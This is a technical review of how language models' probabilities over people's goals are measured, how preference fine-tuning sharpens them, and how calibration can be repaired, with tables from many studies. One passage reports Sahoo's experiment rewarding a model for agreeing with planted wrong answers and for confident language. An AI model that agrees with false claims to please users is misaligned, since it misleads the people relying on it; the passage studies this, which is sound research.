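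A second test compares the prior with the model's predictions of behaviour. The designer asks the model how probable several actions are, and how probable each action is under each goal. By the law of total probability, each action's overall probability should equal the average of its probabilities under the goals, weighted by the prior. Neither test requires knowing what anyone wanted. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) likewise checks forecasts of stock returns years before the outcomes are known. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, someone who pays 1.20 in total for four bets, exactly one of which will pay out 1, is certain to lose 0.20.

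Coherent probabilities can still be wrong. A model that gave every goal the same probability, and predicted people's actions accordingly, would pass both tests. To catch that error, researchers have to ask people what they went into the kitchen for. The share who name each goal should match its prior, and the share whose goal isn't on the list should match the probability of the catch-all. If researchers can collect only a few answers, Potash's results suggest starting with the situations where the model's own probabilities are most inconsistent.

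## What preference fine-tuning does to each kind of number

A goal prior taken from a commercial model usually comes from an assistant. Preference fine-tuning raises the probability of answers that raters like, even if this moves the probabilities away from the frequencies the base model learned. So a method that works on a base model may fail on the assistant built from it.

### Why rewards sharpen a distribution

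In the standard procedure, developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y). They then adjust the language model, π, to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the language model before this step. The KL divergence, now with natural logarithms, penalizes π for moving away from the reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular alternative that trains on the pairs without a separate reward model but has the same optimum.

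To find the optimum, define q(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes q sum to one. If we solve this for r and substitute the result, the objective becomes β log Z − β KL(π‖q). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals q. The best π is therefore

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add an assumption about the raters. They argue that people prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better, and they call this typicality bias. If u(y) is how useful an answer is and α is the strength of the bias, the reward is r(y) = u(y) + α log π_ref(y), and the optimum becomes

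π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

The last factor cancels among equally useful answers, so for them the training has the same effect as raising the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescaling.

If α is three times β, the power is 4. In the kitchen example, the priors of 0.6 for coffee and 0.4 for medication become about 0.84 and 0.16. After the person reaches for a glass, the posterior for coffee is 0.59 instead of 0.30, so the system wrongly favors coffee.

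Zhang and colleagues tested their assumption on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They fitted α to the helpfulness ratings of 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, and got 0.57 with one base model's probabilities and 0.65 with another's. Part of this may be a sensible preference for clear writing, since two correct answers can differ in clarity and clear text may also be more probable.

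These values of α don't give the power in a real assistant. They apply to the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the answer's total log-probability. For a ten-token answer, an α of 0.57 per unit of the average is 0.057 per unit of the total. With β = 0.1, the power would then be about 1.6 instead of 6.7. The calculation also assumes that the ratings and the reward use the same scale, so the power of 4 is only an illustration.

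Training on rewards can sharpen a distribution even if raters don't prefer typical text. Reward models are commonly fitted so that the difference between two answers' rewards equals the log-odds that people prefer the first to the second. If 60% of raters prefer the answer "make coffee" to "take medication", the difference is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of coffee over medication by exp(0.41/0.1), or about 58. A model that started with equal probabilities would then give coffee 0.98, although only 60% of raters preferred it.

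*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect preference collapse. It can also reverse the order of the goals in a goal prior. If 60% of raters preferred the answer about medication, perhaps because it sounds more responsible, the probability of coffee would fall from 0.6 to about 0.03.

### Which numbers the sharpening reaches

String scores and sampling frequencies both come from the model's distribution over answers, so sharpening that distribution distorts both, and switching from one to the other doesn't remove the distortion.

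Grouping sampled answers by meaning doesn't fully help either, because the power applies to each wording's probability separately. Suppose the reference model splits coffee's 0.6 across three wordings (0.30, 0.15 and 0.15) and medication's 0.4 across two (0.36 and 0.04).

| Goal | Total before tuning | Sum of fourth powers | Total after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make coffee | 0.60 | 0.0091 | 0.35 |
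| Take medication | 0.40 | 0.0168 | 0.65 |

After sharpening, medication would be the more probable goal even if we grouped the different wordings of each goal perfectly. Surface-form competition made each goal's total probability hard to measure in the base model, but after sharpening it has changed the totals themselves.

Stated probabilities are partly protected from sharpening. When a model writes a probability, its possible outputs are different numbers, so sharpening mostly makes it write the same number more often. Suppose the reference model answers "50%" with probability 0.2, "60%" with probability 0.5 and "70%" with probability 0.3, which averages 61%. If sharpening raises these probabilities to the fourth power and rescales them to sum to 1, the model writes "60%" about 87% of the time, and the average is still 61%.

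This protection doesn't cover every effect of the training. If raters like confident answers, the reward may favour higher numbers, which would raise the average. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether stated probabilities remain usable after preference fine-tuning.

### Early evidence from factual questions

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that the base model was well calibrated and became less so after preference fine-tuning. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call that report an exception. They checked nine later reports and model cards, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. Readers can therefore learn little from developers' own documents about how large the effect is in recent assistants.

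Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, gave the first broad evidence that a tuned model's stated probabilities can be better calibrated than its sampling frequencies. They tested five tuned models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. For the sampling frequency, they drew ten answers, used another model to match those with the same meaning, and took the share that agreed with the most common answer. For the stated probability, they had the model give either one guess with a probability or four guesses with a probability for each. The table gives the calibration error for two of the models.

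| Model and questions | Sampling frequency | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1, TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Claude 1, SciQ | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 1, TruthfulQA | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |

Stated probabilities were usually better calibrated, except when Claude 1 gave a single guess on two of the three datasets. Asking for four guesses reduced the error on the harder datasets. It is also closer to asking for a goal prior, because the model has to consider alternatives before it gives any numbers.

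Tian and colleagues, whose study is often used as a reason to prefer stated probabilities over token probabilities, had no token probabilities for most of these models and estimated them from ten samples. These estimates could only be multiples of 0.1, although doubling the number of samples for GPT-3.5 made no meaningful difference. For the Claude models, they also kept a default setting that samples only from the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 0.7. Under that setting, a model that gives one token 0.7 and another 0.3 always picks the first, so some of the overconfidence in Claude's samples may come from the setting instead of the training.

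Better-calibrated numbers also weren't always more informative. For Claude 1 and Llama 2 on TriviaQA, sampling frequencies separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated probabilities did.

### Preference-tuned models on multiple-choice questions

Xiao and colleagues measured the probabilities that four open preference-tuned models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, gave to answer letters. On a mixture of general, medical and science questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.14 to 0.20. The models put too much probability on one letter even when it was wrong.

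They chose these models because they were poorly calibrated, so the range doesn't describe assistants in general. The official Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated in their tests, so they used a version that another team had tuned instead. Preference fine-tuning can evidently do serious damage to letter probabilities, but how much depends on how developers carry it out.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which Qwen3-8B received a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for confident language. Sahoo then compared the model's letter probabilities on 1,000 exam questions with those of two other versions of the model.

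| Version of Qwen3-8B | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.097 | 55.6% |
| Further training on correct trivia answers | 0.099 | 53.9% |
| Rewards for agreeing with wrong answers | 0.103 | 54.9% |

The increase from 0.097 to 0.103 was well within chance (p = 0.38). Despite the title, the experiment found no collapse. This is only weak evidence that such rewards are harmless, because the training was short and the model resisted it, having corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts before training. Sahoo calls the starting model both pretrained and instruction-tuned, so the comparison may not start from a true base model.

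### Training on correct answers is different

Many assistants also go through reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The reward depends on whether the answer is right, so typicality bias plays no part. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that this training can still produce overconfidence. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tested it on five sets of such problems. The overconfidence error in the table counts only the bins in which confidence exceeded accuracy.

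| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| Calibration error, token probabilities | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Overconfidence error, token probabilities | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| Calibration error, stated probabilities | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Overconfidence error, stated probabilities | 0.426 | 0.363 |

The overall calibration error fell because the model got more answers right. On one test set, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Stated probabilities had the larger calibration error both before and after training, whereas they usually had the smaller error in Tian and colleagues' study. The advantage of stated probabilities therefore doesn't hold for every model and task.

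Ma and colleagues explain the overconfidence with a proof that the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one correct solution. That conclusion is too strong. When several solutions are correct, any mixture of them earns the same reward, so rewarding correctness allows the model to collapse onto one solution but doesn't require it.

With goals, however, they do require it. Suppose a developer rewards a model with 1 whenever it names the goal of a randomly chosen person in the kitchen. If the model answers "coffee" with probability q, its expected reward is

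0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest at q = 1. The model earns most by always answering "coffee", even though 40% of people want medication.

Most research on calibration after tuning uses questions with one right answer, where a sharper distribution can partly help. If a model raises its probability for the right answer from 0.6 to 0.84, it is right more often. But if a goal's true share is 0.6, any move away from 0.6 makes the goal prior less accurate. Low calibration error on trivia questions is therefore only indirect evidence that an assistant's goal prior is good, and studies of variety are more relevant.

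### Loss of variety in sampled answers

Zhang and colleagues sampled continuations of poems at each training stage of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model with public intermediate versions. They scored how much the continuations of each poem differed in meaning. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and to 10.8% after DPO.

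About 70% of the total loss of variety came before any preference training, so typicality bias in preference data can't explain that part. Other models show a different pattern. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. In that study, for between 40% and 79% of the TruthfulQA questions, the sampled answers all had the same meaning after tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites work showing that the stage with the largest loss differs between model families.

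The format of the prompt can also make answers more alike. Assistants receive their input in a chat template, with markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, found that the markers themselves have this effect, even at high sampling temperatures.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports the most worrying result for a goal prior. A tuned model was given a target distribution over five answers and sampled 200 times at a temperature of 1. When the target was 70% for one answer and 30% for another, all 200 samples were the same. Across the six targets that gave weight to more than one answer, the most common answer made up 98.7% of the samples on average.

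The same paper repeated survey questions 50 times for simulated people with given characteristics. In 57 of 100 combinations of person and question, the answer never changed. A description such as an age group and a region covers many people, as "a person in a kitchen at 7 a.m." does, so the answers should vary. Identical answers could be realistic if each description stood for one individual.

Not every tuned model has this problem. Skobelev and colleagues compared four small instruction-tuned models with people's answers to three large surveys. They measured the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers are the same. For priors of 0.6 and 0.4, this is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If sharpening changed the priors to 0.84 and 0.16, it would be about 0.73, or 1.4 times as high.

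Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 relative to the human answers, while Qwen3.5-2B started close to 1. On programming problems, both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did. Sharpening is therefore common, but designers have to test for it in their own model and task. The ratio also misses some errors. For example, a prior of 0.4 for coffee and 0.6 for medication has the same collision probability as the correct prior but ranks the two goals in the wrong order.

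The distortion should be worst when people disagree. A prior of 1 that someone wants coffee is only 0.05 too high if 95% of people want it, but 0.4 too high if 60% do. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) found this pattern on survey questions from different countries. When no answer had more than 60% of the human responses, a model asked directly put too much probability on one answer. On questions with a clearer majority, the methods the paper compared gave similarly concentrated predictions.

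### What Verbalized Sampling recovers

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method that combines sampling with stated probabilities. The user asks the model to sample several answers from the full distribution and give the probability of each. For the kitchen example, the prompt could read: "Give five possible reasons why this person went into the kitchen, with the probability of each."

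One argument is that a model sharpened by preference fine-tuning gives the most typical response to a prompt. If the prompt asks for one goal, that response is the most common goal. If it asks for a distribution, the response is a typical list of goals with probabilities, which may resemble the distribution the model learned in pretraining. This explains how asking for a distribution could work, but it doesn't guarantee that the most typical list has the right probabilities.

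With Tulu 3, Verbalized Sampling kept the variety score at around 30% after every tuning stage. After DPO, its score was nearly three times that of an ordinary prompt and about two thirds of the base model's.

Two of their other experiments bear more directly on priors. In one, models named US states. Averaged over ten trials, Claude Sonnet 4's stated probabilities had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the frequencies of the states' names in a large collection of web text. Because the comparison was with word frequencies in text, the result doesn't show that the probabilities match what people want.

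In the other experiment, Zhang and colleagues had models play people who were being urged to donate to a charity, then compared the simulated donations with real ones. Verbalized Sampling brought the distribution of amounts closer to the human one. With it, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model that the team had trained on real conversations. This is the best evidence that the method can recover differences between people, but the experiment measured donations after a conversation, not a prior over goals.

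A later comparison casts doubt on how much asking for probabilities helps. The appendix of *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tests prompts on simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a prompt that just asked for all the answers produced 92.8% of them, while the original Verbalized Sampling prompt produced 77.6%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. A plain request for a complete list may therefore work as well or better for finding candidate goals. The test only counts which answers appear, so it doesn't show whether the stated probabilities are any good.

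A designer who uses Verbalized Sampling for a goal prior should weight goals by their stated probabilities, not by how often each goal appears. If all 20 responses list the same five goals, counting gives each goal a prior of 0.2, even if the model gave coffee a probability of 0.6 every time.

### Going back to a base model

The most direct fix is to take string scores or samples from a base model instead of the tuned one. This avoids the effects of all later training, and Nakkiran and colleagues' results on meaning classes suggest that base models can be well calibrated when they answer directly.

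Developers often release only the fine-tuned version of a model, as Xiao and colleagues point out. A base model continues text instead of following instructions, so its numbers reflect how often people write about each goal. A designer with access to both versions could take common goals from the base model's samples and use the fine-tuned model only to group them by meaning.

### Undoing the sharpening with a temperature

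Temperature scaling keeps the tuned model and flattens its probabilities afterwards:

new prior ∝ (old prior)^(1/T)

If training raised every goal's probability to the power 4, setting T = 4 undoes it exactly, and 0.84 and 0.16 go back to 0.6 and 0.4. This works only if training sharpened all goals by the same power. In the example with several wordings, tuning left coffee at 0.35 and medication at 0.65. A temperature of 4 turns these into 0.46 and 0.54, which is closer to the truth but still in the wrong order, because no temperature can change the order of two goals.

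The program should rescale the probabilities of the listed goals after reading them. Raising the sampling temperature T during generation is much riskier, because it also raises the probability of nonsense. Suppose the next token is "coffee" with probability 0.835 or "medication" with probability 0.165, and 10,000 nonsense tokens have a probability of one in a billion each. The total probability of the nonsense tokens is about 0.001% at T = 1 and about 97% at T = 4.

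Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues studied this problem in 14 models in *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026). Useful tokens often ranked below useless ones, so cutting off the least probable tokens either removed valid answers or let invalid ones through. The loss grows with length because each extra token is another chance of error. They also proved, for a simplified kind of distribution, that keeping nearly all outputs valid makes variety shrink exponentially with the number of tokens at which the model has a real choice. Raising the sampling temperature is therefore a poor way to recover rare goals.

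Choosing T also requires data. Tian and colleagues used part of the questions to fit one temperature for each method and dataset. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, this lowered the error of the sampling frequencies from 0.445 to 0.334 and that of the stated probabilities (one guess) from 0.350 to 0.156. A single temperature therefore left much of the error in the sampling frequencies uncorrected.

Xiao and colleagues compared temperature scaling with two kinds of further training, using 3,000 questions with known answers. One, label smoothing, trains the model towards a target slightly below 1 for the correct letter. The other, which they call calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains it to predict the correct letter. The table shows the range of ECE across their four models.

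| Repair | Same datasets | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 to 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.13 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.06 to 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Label smoothing | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.07 |

Further training was more reliable than temperature scaling on a new dataset, although temperature scaling did slightly better for two of the four models. These errors again measure confidence in the correct letter. Baan and colleagues' experiment with RoBERTa showed that adjusting the temperature can nearly remove this kind of error while leaving the distribution far from the human one.

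Sahoo tried a more flexible correction, matrix scaling, which can change the order of the options. Fitted on 200 questions, it cut the error of the model trained with sycophancy rewards from 0.107 to 0.042 on the remaining 800. But this correction was for the letters A to D. A goal prior would need one for the goals themselves, and the designer would have to refit it whenever the list of goals changed.

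### Training on people's own answers

The most natural way to match how often people have each goal is to train the model on what people report. Skobelev and colleagues did this with the three surveys. Each training example contained a description of a demographic group, a question and one real person's answer. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median collision ratio was within 10% of 1 for every combination of model and survey.

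Fine-tuning on smaller amounts of data could make a model worse. Qwen3.5-2B started near the human level, but its median ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 early in training before it came back down. A designer with a few hundred examples should therefore test the model both before and after training, using people whose answers were not in the training data.

This repair suits goals because it doesn't require many people in exactly the same situation. The penalty is the same as in pretraining, so it pushes the model's probabilities towards the share of people who give each answer. One answer from each of thousands of people is enough if the model can generalize between similar situations. For example, researchers could ask 3,000 people what time they last went into their kitchen and why.

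Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the human and model collision probabilities can't differ by more than the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If that divergence is 0.01, the difference is at most 0.1. Reducing the usual training penalty far enough must therefore bring variety close to the human level, whether it was too high or too low before.

### Rewarding accurate stated probabilities

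Developers can also train a model to state better probabilities, but the result depends on the reward they choose. Suppose 60% of people want coffee, and the model states a probability c that the next person wants coffee. The outcome is 1 if that person does and 0 otherwise. The table compares two penalties, averaged over people.

| Stated probability | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
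|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The absolute error is lowest at 1.0, so training on it would teach the model to exaggerate. The squared error (the Brier score) is lowest at the true share of 0.6, so it is a proper scoring rule.

Ma and colleagues tested RLCR, a method that adds the Brier score to the reward for correct answers. On their mathematics problems, the error of the stated probabilities was 0.139 after RLCR, compared with 0.372 after ordinary training. Accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 57.4% for the ordinarily trained model when it also had to state its confidence. Their own method, DCPO, rewards the solution and the stated confidence separately. Its error was 0.128 and its accuracy was 60.8%.

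DCPO uses the absolute error, but it avoids much of the exaggeration by comparing the model's confidence partly with the share of correct answers among eight attempts at the same problem. For goals, the equivalent would be the share of several people in the same situation who have a given goal. If the designer has only one person's goal for each situation, the Brier score is the safer choice.

Low calibration error shouldn't be the target alone. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model only to reduce its calibration error, it moved towards random guessing. Its calibration error was near zero, but its accuracy on four-option questions was 25%. A goal prior trained that way could give the same probability that a person wants coffee at every hour of the day and still look perfectly calibrated.

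## Do the three methods agree, and which is closest to what people want?

The three methods measure two different things. Token probabilities and sampling frequencies both describe what a model is likely to output. If a model gives the letter for coffee a probability of 0.84 and answers without reasoning at a temperature of 1, about 84 of 100 sampled answers will be that letter. A stated probability need not match the output distribution. A model can write that 60 people in 100 want coffee and still answer "coffee" every time someone asks what one person wants.

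### How far apart the answers can be

The clearest example of disagreement between methods comes from a pilot in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026), which asked Llama 3.3 70B where a traveller from Indianapolis would fly. In 300 separate calls at a temperature of 0.2, the model named Chicago O'Hare every time. At a temperature of 1, it named O'Hare in 97% of calls and Chicago's other airport, Midway, in the rest. But when asked to write a probability for each of 300 airports, the model spread the probability over about 35 of them.

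The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two methods, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64 at the lower temperature and 0.61 at the higher one. At the lower temperature, every sample named O'Hare, so the divergence depends only on the stated probability of O'Hare, and 0.64 corresponds to a probability of about 0.18. The pilot had no human data, but it is hard to believe that everyone flying from Indianapolis wants to go to Chicago, which is a few hours away by car.

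The pilot used one model and one departure airport. It also left out string scores, because scoring 300 airport codes of several tokens each would have taken 300 to 900 runs of the model per distribution.

The main study used only stated probabilities. Huang, Diggans and colleagues tested nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on air travel, and checked some of the results on restaurants in Indianapolis and on kitchen and household products. They repeated each question up to 20 times. The most probable options settled after a few answers, while the rare ones kept changing. This unstable part was large in the air travel tests, where 37 to 40% of the probability lay outside the top five destinations.

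Different sizes of Llama gave very different distributions. The published divergences for air travel use natural logarithms, so their maximum possible value is 0.69. The last column of the table converts them to the pilot's scale.

| What changed | Divergence as published | On a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B to 405B | 0.365 | 0.53 |
| Llama 8B to 70B | 0.474 | 0.68 |
| Llama 8B to 405B | 0.501 | 0.72 |
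| Adding a description of the traveller | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Traveller's education | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Small departure airport to large one | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Traveller's age | 0.33 | 0.48 |

The 70B and 405B models agreed on the most probable destination for only 30% of the 20 traveller descriptions. Huang, Diggans and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the prompt. That holds best for the 8B model, since the difference between the two larger models was not clearly bigger than the effects of age or airport. The Llama figures are averages over 20 descriptions, whereas the other families were tested with one. With a single description, Llama's published divergences fall to between 0.17 and 0.33.

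Most of the prompt changes in the table change the situation. A 70-year-old and a 20-year-old probably want to fly to different places, so a good prior should change with age. Rewording the prompt or shuffling the list shouldn't matter, and these changed summary measures such as the number of destinations by only about 10% on average. But swapping one Llama model for another changed the prior at least as much as changing the traveller's age did, which is worrying.

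All of this tests stability, which doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that gave every airport the same probability would be perfectly stable but a poor guide to what travellers want. Disagreement does limit accuracy, however. The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves like a distance, so if two distributions differ, at least one of them is half that distance or more from the truth. Squaring this means that at least one has a divergence from the truth of a quarter or more of the divergence between the two. For Llama 8B and 405B, at least one must therefore have an average divergence of 0.18 or more from what travellers want. That is about twice the divergence between a true distribution of 0.6 and 0.4 and a model's estimate of 0.9 and 0.1.

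### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Many experiments have found the same gap with coins and dice. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) asked models to output "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the requested probability was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls. All eight models tested switched abruptly from almost always "0" to almost always "1" as the requested probability passed 50%. Raising Gemini's temperature to 2 made almost no difference.

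A more realistic task gave the same result. A piece of genetic code matched two genes equally well, and 1,000 earlier matches had gone to the first gene and 1,500 to the second. All five models calculated that they should choose the first gene 40% of the time, but they almost never chose it.

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) measured this error in *Flipping Against All Odds*. They requested each probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with 100 separate calls for each. Llama 3.1 70B's frequencies differed from the requested probabilities by 0.20 on average, and by 0.12 with the best of four wordings. But the same model was good at rejecting wrong descriptions of a set of real coin flips.

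Their remedy, verbalized rejection sampling, has a program propose outcomes at random and the model accept or reject them. To get coffee 60% of the time and medication 40%, the program would propose each half the time. The model should accept every coffee proposal and two thirds of the medication proposals. Accepted coffee then makes up 50% of all proposals and accepted medication 33%, which is a 60/40 split. If the model accepts medication with probability 0.77 instead of 0.67, its share only rises to 43%. With this method, Llama's average error fell from 0.20 to 0.06. But the designer has to know the probabilities already, so the method can't supply a goal prior, and the designer could use a random number generator instead.

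Newer models have the same problem. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three Gemini models to inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability. Over 1,024 calls, every model inspected at least one server less than 4% of the time. The researchers also measured the token probabilities of two small models that were supposed to pick a digit from 0 to 9 at random. Qwen3-8B gave one digit a probability of 66%, whereas its base model gave every digit between 5% and 14%. OLMo 3 7B showed a similar difference, which suggests that much of the failure comes from the training that follows the base model.

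*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) reports the worst result, with 10 of 11 models failing on all 15 distributions when each draw was a separate call. But its test is stricter than a goal prior needs. With 1,000 draws, a coin that should land heads 70% of the time fails if the frequency is off by about 4 percentage points, and an error of that size would hardly affect the kitchen example.

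Asking for many draws in one answer works better, because the model can adjust each draw based on the earlier ones. This adjustment makes the token probabilities misleading. *D-Models and E-Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) had models write long lists of digits in which no digit was supposed to make up more than 20% of the list. In models such as Qwen 2.5, the most probable digit at each step had an average probability above 0.9, but the finished lists were close to the requested mix. A program that has a model write a list of sample goals should therefore count the goals in the list and ignore the token probabilities.

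### What carries over to naming goals

A model that fails to simulate a coin flip may still succeed at naming goals. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failing to match a distribution given in the prompt from covering too little of the range of valid answers. To match a given distribution, the model has to turn an instruction such as "45%" into token probabilities, which ordinary text gives it little practice in. A base model that continues "At 7 a.m. she went into the kitchen to" has no such instruction to follow. It learned the frequencies of different continuations directly, so it can reproduce them without being able to describe them.

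The coin tests also make stated probabilities look better than they are, because the prompt contains the right number and the model only has to copy it. For a person's goals, the model has to estimate the number.

But the airport pilot shows that samples can collapse to a single answer even when the prompt doesn't mention probability. An assistant that treats "What did this person go in to do?" as a question with a best answer will tend to give that answer every time, especially if it reasons first. Telling it to pick a goal at random, in proportion to how common each goal is, may not help, because it then has to make a random choice, as it does when asked to flip a coin. Before using an assistant's sampling frequencies, a designer should check that its answers vary at all.

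### Comparisons with human answers

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) provides the most direct comparison of accuracy. It used 100 questions from US opinion polls, 100 from international surveys, and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The models had to reproduce the answers of a group, such as Democrats or the people of one country. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human distribution, so lower is better.

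| Model | Stated | 30 draws in one answer | Token probabilities | Token probabilities after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

Stated probabilities were the most accurate for every model. Raw token probabilities were less accurate than an equal split among the options, which scored 0.363. On the two sets of questions where people also guessed the group's answers, GPT-4's stated probabilities were somewhat more accurate than the human guesses (0.204 compared with 0.250).

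Some features of the test favoured stated probabilities. In half of the conditions, the prompt included the real distributions for up to five other questions, which shows a model what such distributions look like. The token probabilities came from a prompt to answer as a member of the group, which encourages the most typical answer. The 30 draws were also at a disadvantage, because even 30 draws from the real distribution would be off by 0.115 on average. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, a fitted temperature closed most of the gap, so the main problem with their token probabilities was that they were too sharp. For Llama it barely helped. All five models were assistants, so the test didn't measure how a base model would do.

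*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared stated distributions with repeated answers from recent models on nine tasks, using data from economic games and a personality survey. It measured the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to match the human ones. The games use a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Games, repeated answers | Games, stated | Survey items, repeated answers | Survey items, stated |
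|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 | 0.43 | 0.78 |

The stated distributions were much closer for the three general-purpose models. In one game, where players divide money with a stranger, 11 of the 20 models had exactly the same distance from the human distribution. We would expect this if each model gave the same answer every time.

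Centaur shows the opposite pattern. Fine-tuning it on people's choices in psychology experiments made its samples vary about as much as people's choices do, but left it bad at describing distributions. So the best method depends on the model's training. Stating a distribution wasn't always better for the general-purpose models either. When they guessed people's ages from personality scores, repeated answers were closer for several of them, including Claude Opus 5 (3.7 compared with 5.9). Huang, Xie and colleagues did not test token probabilities.

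Liu and colleagues used questions from the World Values Survey to score how well three models' distributions matched human answers in 66 countries and regions, from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Stated distributions scored 0.84 to 0.88 and token probabilities 0.77 to 0.80. The two methods were about equally good at identifying the most common human answer, even though they disagreed on it for 37% of the questions. Stated distributions scored higher because they were only slightly flatter than the human ones, while token probabilities were far too concentrated.

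Liu and colleagues combined the two methods in a weighted average, w × token probabilities + (1 − w) × stated probabilities, and tested it on six models and three surveys. The mixture matched the human answers less well than stated probabilities alone, with an average total variation distance of 0.34 compared with 0.29. But they chose the weight to preserve the model's own top answer, so a weight chosen for accuracy might do better.

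*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* uses stated distributions because of Meister and colleagues' results and doesn't compare the methods again, so it isn't further evidence for them. Tian and colleagues' work on factual questions and the Verbalized Sampling experiment on donations do support stated distributions, but neither measures goals.

### Why goals may be different

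Flat distributions tend to score well on opinion surveys. Meister and colleagues chose questions on which people disagree, and Liu and colleagues found that one model's stated distributions matched Mongolian answers better than those of almost any other country, apparently because the Mongolian answers were spread nearly evenly. Suppose four options have true shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. An equal split has a total variation distance of 0.1 from the true shares, while putting everything on the first option gives 0.7. If the true shares are instead 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the equal split is off by 0.6 and the single guess by 0.15. Some situations are like this second case. Most people who walk up to a ticket machine want a ticket, so a method that puts most of the probability on one option would do less harm there than it does in surveys.

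Survey answers also usually have an order. The Wasserstein distance gives partial credit for a near miss, such as predicting "very likely" when the answer is "somewhat likely". Goals, such as those involving medication, coffee or the cat, have no such order.

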